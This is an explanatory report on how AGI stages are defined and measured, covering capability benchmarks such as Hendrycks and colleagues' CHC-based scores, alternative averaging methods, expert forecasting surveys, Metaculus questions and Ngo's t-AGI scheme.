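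Legg said that AI had not reached minimal AGI. The systems of late 2025 could speak about 150 languages and knew facts about the New Zealand suburb where he grew up. But they were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as a person does in a new job. They were also weak at visual reasoning. For example, they might not realise that a blue car looked smaller than a red one only because it was further away. Legg saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing these problems. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

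Legg proposed a two-part test for minimal AGI. First, the system takes a large collection of tests, perhaps thousands, for which the testers know typical human performance. If it fails any of them, it isn't a minimal AGI. If it passes them all, a team spends a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may look inside the system and try whatever it likes. If the team finds no such task, Legg would call the system a minimal AGI for most practical purposes.

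Minimal AGI is easier to reach than Competent AGI in one way, because the system has to match typical people instead of skilled ones, but harder in another, because it has to succeed at every task instead of most. A system that is an excellent lawyer and programmer but can't learn a card game might be a Competent AGI without being a minimal one.

Requiring success at every task is also hard to reconcile with Legg's wish not to exclude ordinary people. Suppose that a test has 100 tasks and 95% of adults can do each one. If ability at each task were independent of ability at the others, only about 0.6% of adults could do all 100. Abilities tend to go together, so the real figure would be higher, but with thousands of tasks most people might still fail at least one. The levels paper, which Legg helped to write, would exclude fewer people because it expects the required share of tasks to be below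 100%.

### Trying to measure the levels

Nobody can use the levels as a test, because the paper includes no benchmark. Scientific American pointed out in 2024 that the paper doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many a system must perform to count as general rather than narrow, or how to establish human skill levels for comparison. Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author, replied that determining the right tasks was "an active area of research". The paper acknowledges these gaps and says that people from many organisations and disciplines should help fill them.

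Besides choosing the tasks, someone has to decide who counts as skilled at them. Suppose 1,000 adults in a town know the rules of chess, and the best 100 belong to a club. A program that beats the other 900 and half of the club is at the 95th percentile of people who can play, which makes it an Expert. Compared with the club alone, it is at the 50th percentile and only Competent. For some tasks, there is hardly a distribution of human skill to compare against. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists do, but it is hard to say who the median skilled adult at that task would be.

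DeepMind researchers published two papers on measurement in early 2026. The first, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), states its authors' opinions, not company policy. It describes a system's level of AGI as the "floor" of its general capability, with spikes of greater ability above it. This favours the stricter reading of "most", since the weakest skills determine the floor.

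To compare a model's skills with one another, they convert each score into a *z*-score:

*z* = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

A *z*-score of 1 means one standard deviation above the human mean. Each score is capped at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one enormous strength doesn't outweigh everything else. The standard deviation of a model's *z*-scores is its "jaggedness index", which is zero if the model is equally far above or below humans at everything. The worked example uses the AIME, an American mathematics competition marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

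| Test | Human mean (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20; *z* = 1.99 | 14.25; *z* = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8 points) | 41%; *z* = −1.02 | 75%; *z* = 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

If human scores follow a normal distribution, Gemini 2.5 Pro was at about the 97th percentile in mathematics but only the 16th on the puzzles. That makes it Expert in mathematics and below Competent on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro was at about the 99th percentile in mathematics and the 68th on the puzzles, so it was at least Competent on both tests.

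Two tests can't establish a level, and the figures are meant only as an illustration. The human groups also don't match the skilled adults that the levels use for comparison. The mathematics scores come from a competition for school students, who are skilled but mostly aren't adults, and the puzzle scores come from people with no particular expertise.

The second paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a full programme of tests. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would give a system and a large sample of people the same private tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people the system beats. The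 result is a profile of ten percentiles. A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work.

"Metacognition" has a narrower meaning here than in the levels paper. It covers a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. Learning is a separate faculty, and theory of mind comes under social cognition.

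So far the paper's profiles describe only hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. These include the abilities that the levels paper describes as essential to generality. Many good tests of other faculties are public, so their answers may be in a model's training data. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, to attract better tests.

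Even a complete set of these tests wouldn't show which level a system had reached, because the levels compare systems with people skilled at each task. Burnell and colleagues instead propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This group is easier to recruit than skilled practitioners of every task, and testers don't have to decide who counts as skilled. But a system that scores above the group's median on a law test may score far below the median lawyer.

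The tests also try to isolate each faculty, while the levels paper called for tasks that resemble real life. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to learn how each faculty affects practical work, and that anyone planning to use a system for a particular job must also test it on that job.

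## Scoring AI against a well-educated adult

Burnell and colleagues' profiles are still hypothetical, but an earlier scheme has produced scores for real models. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57%. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.

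The paper's 33 authors include Marcus, who had rejected the claim that AGI arrived in 2023, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the tests. That theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of intelligence, named after three other psychologists. Over about a century, researchers gave people many different mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. CHC arranges the results in three layers, with general intelligence, or *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this structure, some only implicitly.

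Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, comprehension, composition, correct English | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
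| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
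| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Ten of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4 come from sight and hearing, because the researchers rated GPT-4 as having neither. Another 17 come from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 at storing memories, retrieving them or working quickly.

The researchers chose equal weights to reward breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. The choice has some odd results for narrower skills, such as making keeping a musical beat worth 1%, the same as planning. The domains leave out physical skills, and the total isn't meant to predict which jobs AI will take over. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a machine that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

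### How the tests work

The paper describes tasks and gives sample questions instead of setting a fixed exam. Where a suitable test already exists, the paper often sets a pass mark on it. In science, for example, a model can earn 1% by getting the top grade in physics, chemistry or biology in the Advanced Placement exams for American secondary school students, or 2% by doing so in two of the three subjects. Anyone can set the tasks, mark the answers by hand and publish an estimate. Because companies sometimes train models on questions very similar to those in the tests, Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to also reword the questions.

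Many of the tasks in long-term memory storage are easy for people. A tester introduces the AI to several fictional characters, each with an occupation and a hobby. After "48 hours' worth of experiences", the tester starts a new session and asks which character is the botanist. Other tasks include recalling the plot of a 3,000-word story, using a cipher learned two days earlier and listing a set of 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy. After a week's worth of experiences, the AI should still sign off a user's emails as the user asked, without a reminder. Testers use a new session because a language model can refer back to anything in the current one, which would make this a test of working memory. They must also turn off external tools such as internet search. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part.

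Induction, the ability to work out a rule from examples, comes under on-the-spot reasoning and is worth 4%. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person sees a grid of patterns with one missing and picks the piece that completes it. The researchers use two private sets of these puzzles, so the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data. They present the puzzles both in pictures and in words, and work out what percentile the model would reach among people. In each format, a model earns 1% for reaching the 50th percentile and another 1% for reaching the 90th. GPT-5 earned 2% in total and GPT-4 earned nothing.

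A model can score zero on an ability it partly has. A model at the 45th percentile on Raven's puzzles gets the same zero as one that can't do them at all. To earn the 4% for not making things up, a model must give invented answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in a standard factual quiz, so cutting the rate from 50% to 6% would add nothing to its score.

Most well-educated adults could not get full marks. A perfect score requires reaching the 90th percentile on Raven's puzzles, which only one person in ten does, though the share is probably higher among the well educated. It also requires competition-level algebra, multivariable calculus and generating a short video, which nobody can do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested abilities, and that a college degree is not enough. An AI that did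 as well as a typical graduate would therefore score below 100% and would not be AGI on this scale.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several families of AGI definition, rates this one highly for stating precisely which humans to compare AI with. The rating is fair for the one-sentence definition, but the tests set a higher standard. The paper also notes that the definition doesn't state whether a system can qualify if it does tasks only when prompted. Most of the sample tasks begin with a question or an instruction, which suggests that it can.

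### What an average can hide

GPT-5 scored 57% despite earning nothing for long-term memory storage. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an arithmetic mean of the domains lets strengths make up for a missing ability. An AI with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI even if the AI forgets every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example in their paper, warning that such a system would have a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the score for each domain as well as the total.

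Fourati proposes using the generalised mean, in which a number *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

AGI(*p*) = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the domain scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down further. The formula doesn't work when *p* is 0, so the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, takes its place. When *p* is −1, the result is the harmonic mean. A score of zero would make the harmonic mean impossible to calculate, so Fourati replaces any zero with 0.000001.

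For the AI with nine perfect scores and one zero, the calculation goes like this:

- **Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1):** 9 ÷ 10, or 90%.
- **Geometric mean (*p* = 0):** the tenth root of 0.000001, or about 25%.
- **Harmonic mean (*p* = −1):** 10 ÷ (9 + 1,000,000), or about 0.001%.

Fourati's final score is the average result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which for this AI is about 38%. The recomputed scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which start from the earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, fall just as sharply:

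| Measure | Nine perfect scores and one zero | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 90% | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 81% | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 25% | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0.001% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 38% | 7% | 24% |

The objection undermines the idea that a score of 57% puts GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI. The missing 43 points include abilities on which GPT-5 had made no progress since GPT-4, and they could take far longer to gain than the first 57. The objection does not change the threshold for AGI, because an AI reaches 100% only with full marks in every domain, and every kind of mean is then also 100%.

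The recomputed scores have problems too. The replacement for zero, which keeps the calculation from breaking down, has a large effect on the result. If it were 0.01, the geometric mean in the example would be 63% instead of 25%. Fourati also tries geometric means within each domain, and GPT-5's score for hearing drops from 60% to about 1%. That score describes GPT-5 poorly, since it got full marks for transcribing speech, though it got none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling apart the sounds within words.

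Fourati supports the new totals by noting that they are close to the models' scores on other difficult tests. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18%, depending on the version, on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, which is nearer to its new total of 24% than to its ordinary average of 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning test, close to its new total of 7%. This is weak evidence, because the share of puzzles a model solves is not a measure of its progress towards AGI. Scores on an easier set of puzzles might have matched the ordinary average just as closely.

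The measure is more convincing as a guide to what developers should fix. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0% to 30% of full marks, its arithmetic mean would rise by three points, as it would for the same gain in any other domain. Its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. The size of that jump depends on the value substituted for zero, but a small improvement always raises the geometric mean most when it is in the weakest domain.

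### Whether human tests work on machines

According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without drawing on psychologists' work on measuring it. *A Definition of AGI* does draw on that work, but a test validated on people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Raven's puzzles, for example, are useful for testing people largely because people who score well on them tend to score well on other mental tests.

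In humans, reasoning strongly predicts other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this may not hold for AI, so they give reasoning the same 10% weight as every other domain. They treat a model's score on Raven's puzzles as a measure of inductive reasoning, not of overall intelligence.

They also test narrow abilities one by one, because a model may complete a broader task by using a strength to work around a weakness. They call these workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model with no lasting memory can seem to have one if its user pastes all the background into every session. This is expensive, and the researchers expect it to fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context.

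Testing ten abilities separately avoids assuming that one of them predicts the rest, but the list of ten still comes from studies of how people differ. People also acquire these abilities differently from AI models. The psychologist Raymond Cattell hypothesised that people use fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new situations, to build up crystallised intelligence, their learned knowledge and skills (described in Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning. In a person, so much knowledge would be good evidence of an ability to reason, but GPT-4 had absorbed it from text.

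The same doubt applies to the argument for penalising uneven profiles. Fourati cites evidence that weak working memory limits reasoning and learning in people. GPT-5 earned only 4 of the 10 points for working memory but all 10 for mathematics, so weak working memory does not seem to have limited it in the same way.

One way to settle the matter would be to score many models and check how well their scores predict their performance at practical work, but the two models scored so far are far too few for that.

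### Newer models and the zero for memory

No model released in 2026 appears to have a published score on this scale. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati calculated the coherence-based measure for a slightly later model, Gemini 3 Pro, and got 67%, but used 17 ordinary benchmarks instead of the ten domains. None of the 17 tests memory across sessions, so the figure isn't comparable with GPT-5's 24%.

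Tests of individual abilities suggest that the 2025 profile is out of date. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.96 out of 1 on a demanding test of spatial working memory, up from 0.48 for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Long-term memory storage is harder to judge because developers now attach separate memory systems to their models. *Cognis* (2026) describes one that works with several models. Its developers report that, with Claude Opus 4.6, it correctly answered 92.5% of the questions about time on LongMemEval, a test of memory across many conversations. Another AI model graded the answers.

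The agent in *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) runs on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and keeps its memories in a text list. The researchers gave it ten simulated days of conversation. Each day had 130,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about as much as an American reads or hears in a day. Every night the model goes through the day's transcript and edits the list, and at the start of each day it reads the whole list. Its weights, the internal numbers set during training, never change.

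Such an agent might still score zero, depending on how the grader reads the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools from the memory tests and regard looking facts up in a database as a workaround. They suggest a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. But the tasks only require the AI to name the botanist or sign off the email correctly in a new session, and an agent with a well-kept list could probably do many of them.

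A strict grader could argue that an AI should take memory tests without notes, as people do. A more lenient one could reply that the notes are part of the system, and that by Morris and colleagues' first principle only the results matter. The decision is worth up to ten points, which could determine whether an AI with full marks in the other nine domains counts as AGI.

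## How the chosen stage changes the forecast date in expert surveys

In forecasting surveys, experts estimate when AI will reach a given stage. A small change in the description of that stage can move their estimates by decades.

Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, show this unusually clearly. They ask AI researchers when machines will outdo people at everything. The question is worded in two ways that mean nearly the same thing, and each version goes to a different group of researchers. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led the survey four times. It ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

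### Every task or every occupation

Some participants estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which AI Impacts defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimate when "full automation of labor" will arrive, which is "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

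Both questions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts as soon as machines could do it, even if every employer still hires people.

HLMI is a much higher stage than most of those called AGI, because it includes physical work such as roofing and requires success at every task. People still often quote the HLMI date as a forecast for AGI.

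Full automation should logically not come after HLMI, because once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation could be left. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an online essay, explains that Grace meant "task" very broadly, counting a whole occupation as one complicated task. On that reading, HLMI should arrive a little later than full automation, because it includes other tasks as well as every occupation.

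Researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to arrive before full automation of labor in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Grace and her colleagues emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They had 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The combined forecast from 1,714 answers about HLMI gives a 50% chance by 2047, while the forecast from 774 answers about full automation gives a 50% chance by 2116.

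The four surveys all show the same pattern:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2138 date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports on the first survey and gives the wait as 122 years. Only 352 researchers took part in that survey, so its figures are less certain than the later ones.

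A forecaster who saw only the HLMI column might conclude that researchers expected machines to take over all human work within about two decades of the latest survey, rather than around the end of the century, as the other column suggests.

### How the answers become one date

The years 2047 and 2116 are calculated from participants' answers, and no participant has to name either one. AI Impacts asks half of each group for the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the stage arriving. It asks the other half for the chance of arrival by set dates, which in the HLMI question are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, which gives that person's chance of arrival by any year, and averages everyone's curves.

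A single forecast date can hide deep disagreement between people who expect the stage soon and people who expect it in a century or never. Suppose a survey had only two participants, one who thinks there is an 80% chance of HLMI by 2060 and one who thinks there is a 20% chance. The average is 50%, so 2060 becomes the headline date, even though neither participant thinks the chance by then is 50%.

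Distant dates also depend heavily on the fitted curves. The year 2116 was 93 years away when the 2023 participants answered. For anyone asked only about the next few decades, the forecast for the 2110s is extrapolated from the curve fitted to their answers.

The two forecasts are ten years apart at the 10% mark but 69 years apart at the 50% mark. The 2023 participants gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. Most of the difference is about how long the last and hardest work might take to automate.

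AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* argues against quoting a single median. It pools the two questions and suggests saying that experts see a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a better summary because it shows the uncertainty. But pooling alone can't explain the 20% figure. The usual method gives HLMI about a 50% chance by 2048, so even if everyone asked about occupations had said 0%, a simple average of the two groups would be about 25%. The reanalysis must also combine individual answers differently, so the choice of statistics can move the date as well as the choice of stage.

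### Why near-equivalent questions came out decades apart

The two groups were probably not very different people, since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. That leaves the questions themselves.

The word "task" may explain part of the difference in forecast dates. Grace meant it to include whole occupations, and the definition of full automation uses it that way, since machines must be able to "carry out the task" of any occupation. But most people use "task" for something smaller, such as drafting a letter or fitting a tap. A researcher who pictures a long list of small tasks may think machines will soon manage all of them, but doubt that a machine could be a good head teacher. A head teacher must notice which small tasks need doing and take responsibility when they conflict, and these duties are easy to leave off the list.

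The order of the questions probably matters too. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, the full-automation group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated before giving a date for all occupations.

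This warm-up draws attention to the occupation that would be hardest to automate, and the date for automating "all" occupations depends on the last one. If machines could do 999 occupations out of 1,000 by 2045 but couldn't do the last until 2110, full automation would arrive in 2110. The date for "every task" likewise depends on the slowest task, but nobody asked the HLMI group to name it. AI Impacts could check how much this difference matters by giving both groups the same warm-up.

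Some participants may also have had adoption in mind, despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey's wording excludes deployment. If specialists can read the question this way, researchers answering quickly could too, and the phrase "automation of labor" does suggest a change in the workforce.

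There is little direct evidence for any of these explanations. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the latest survey's researchers are unsure why the gap is so large, though they suggest that the different definitions and wording contribute.

The abbreviation HLMI can also cause confusion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from 2019, uses it to mean "human-level machine intelligence" for most participants. Machines reach this stage when they can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The tasks come from O*NET, an American database of occupations. Machines can reach this stage while falling short on almost a tenth of the tasks, and they don't have to be cheap, so its date does not belong on the same chart as AI Impacts' dates.

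### The survey published in September 2026

The dates 2042 and 2098 in the last row of the table come from the newest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team invited people at 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

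The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 years in this one. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved 13 years closer. The date for full automation has moved 66 years closer since 2022, though it was further away to begin with.

Researchers gave the 2042 forecast in December 2024. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, says that AI agents became useful for substantial programming projects only at the end of 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026), he said that the year's evidence had shortened his own forecast by about a year, though he dates AGI partly by the automation of AI research. A survey today might well give an earlier date than 2042.

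The sample may also push the date later. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. It is unclear whether this makes the forecast less accurate, since these researchers know more about the newest systems but also have reasons to believe in their employers' plans.

The surveys cover stages below and above HLMI. In 2023, participants also estimated when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do the task within a year. They gave several tasks, including building a payment-processing website from scratch, at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. Other participants assumed that HLMI already existed and estimated how soon afterward machines would be *vastly* better than humans at all professions.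 The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. A journalist could therefore report 2028, 2047, 2116 or a later date for when AI overtakes people, all based on answers from the same group of researchers in the same month.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, tries to avoid this vagueness by listing four tests in each of its two main AGI questions. A question resolves when a single AI system can pass all four.

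| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and common sense | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas | Average at least 90% on a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, with at least 75% in each |
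| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people |
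| Median forecast in late July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that is easy for people to interpret but hard to work out from grammar alone. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows that "it" is the trophy.

Both questions require one integrated system that can, for instance, explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game. This requirement excludes a bundle of separate programs such as MIRI's "Kludge AI".

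The two medians are about four years apart, and the tests may explain the gap. Language models write code and answer exam questions well, but assembling a model car requires a robot with dexterous hands, and the question can't resolve without one.

None of the weaker question's four tests resembles a job, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to keep a company's books. An AI could also do most of an accountant's work while the question stays open because nobody has trained it on the 1984 video game used in one of the tests. The mathematics test also requires that the system has seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which outsiders usually can't check. The August 2028 date is therefore partly a forecast of whether someone will run the right tests and disclose enough about them.

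*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found that over about five years expert forecasts for AGI had shifted from around mid-century towards the near term, and that by early 2026 the central estimates on prediction markets were in the 2030s. Some of that shift reflects real progress, but the dates can't simply be averaged because questions on different markets and websites concern different stages.

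### A panel that has to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies how to improve forecasts, regularly surveys specialists through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In April and May 2026, it asked about a demanding version of AGI, an AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In DeepMind's terms, this means Expert performance in all such occupations, not just at most tasks. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests.

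Both dates are conditional on most panellists agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute first asked how likely this was, and the median answer was 80%. The dates therefore leave out the possibility that AGI arrives after 2100 or never.

Leaving out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century makes the dates earlier. A forecaster who gives exactly the experts' median answers sees an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), at some date after 2050 that depends on the rest of the forecast. AI Impacts' HLMI question has a milder condition, which is that science continues without major disruption.

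The event being forecast is agreement among panellists, which also affects the date. An AI might meet the definition for years before most of them accept that it does, as the argument over GPT-4 suggests. They might also agree too early because they are impressed by a system that later proves unreliable.

The institute misdescribed the answers to a question of this kind in 2025. It had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later say that each was closest to the truth. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's summary said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. That is a different claim, because someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may also be sure that the majority won't.

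An online critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), objected to this and to how the question was framed. The institute then rightly corrected its report to say that experts expected 23% of panellists to choose the scenario, as a later comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records.

The stage doesn't explain every difference between surveys. The institute's AGI looks easier to reach than AI Impacts' HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and doesn't have to be cheap. Its experts also answered more than a year later, after a period of rapid progress. Yet their median is 2050, compared with 2042 for HLMI. The gap could come from the different respondents or from the different question structure. Random assignment rules out differences between respondents as an explanation within a single AI Impacts survey, but not between surveys.

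### Precise questions and what they leave out

This seems to favour questions that are as exact as possible. Forecasters can find out whether they were right about a precise question. Precision also keeps the stage fixed, so a change in the forecast date from one year to the next reflects a change of opinion about the same stage.

In the essay *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord disagrees that precision should come first. He compares AGI to a cloud, which has a clear enough outline from far away but is much less useful as a landmark up close. He prefers to forecast when AI will be capable enough to change civilisation dramatically. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress.

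A critic replied that these events are very different from one another, and that each is as vague as AGI. People could argue for years about whether an AI *could* take over, or whether an unemployed person is permanently unemployable. Such milestones might become useless for settling arguments about dates just when they are needed.

Ord accepts that his examples are vague and might happen at different times. But his aim is to find out how long people have to finish work that must be done before AI transforms the world, such as making sure that advanced systems have safe goals. A forecast of when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs would be easier to check, but he would then need another forecast of how that date relates to the deadline he cares about. He would also have to worry about the last 1% of those jobs, some of which might stay with humans because the law requires a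 responsible person or because clients want a personal relationship.

Careful wording can answer part of Ord's objection. AI Impacts tells participants to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, which removes many of his awkward cases. But the answer to a question about every occupation still depends on the one that is hardest to automate. The world might be transformed when machines can do 90% of jobs, decades before they can do them all. Ord's objection therefore applies most strongly to thresholds of "all" or "99%", and a forecaster could address much of it by asking for the dates of 50%, 90% and 99% together.

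His own milestones have the opposite weakness. If people still disagree in 2040 about whether AI could take over, nobody will be able to tell whether a forecast of 2035 was wrong. A rough idea of how much time is left is enough for planning a career, but judging which forecasters to trust requires a question that will eventually have an answer.

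## Stages defined by task length and by removing humans

To answer the survey questions about HLMI and AGI, people have to imagine a machine as good as a human worker. Two other schemes try to replace that comparison with something an observer could measure. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed grading an AI system by how much time human experts would need to do better. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Her 2026 scheme is based on what would happen to an industry's output if either all the people or all the AI in it disappeared.

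### Ngo's t-AGI

Ngo calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. He gave examples for six values of *t*:

| Time *t* | Tasks on which the system must beat experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising objects in a picture, telling whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up a fact |
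| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, learning the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, developing an app, reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing an operating system, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Almost everything |

The time limit applies only to the human experts. Ngo set aside how long the AI takes and how many copies of it run, because he expected that an AI able to do a task at all would nearly always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. He compared the AI with experts because most people have little experience with most tasks.

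Ngo thought length mattered because staying coherent over a long task is hard for both people and machines. The longer a language model works, the further it gets from its training data, and training it on long tasks takes more computing power and time. The ladder stops at a year because he thought longer projects almost always split into parts that don't require anyone to understand the whole. His example of a longer project was the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but Andrew Wiles worked on that for about seven years, mostly alone, so it may be a better example of a project that doesn't split.

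He also expected any system that reached a given stage to be far better than every human at tasks a hundred times shorter. A 1-day AGI would therefore be hugely superhuman at tasks that take a few minutes, so the scheme predicts a jagged profile of abilities.

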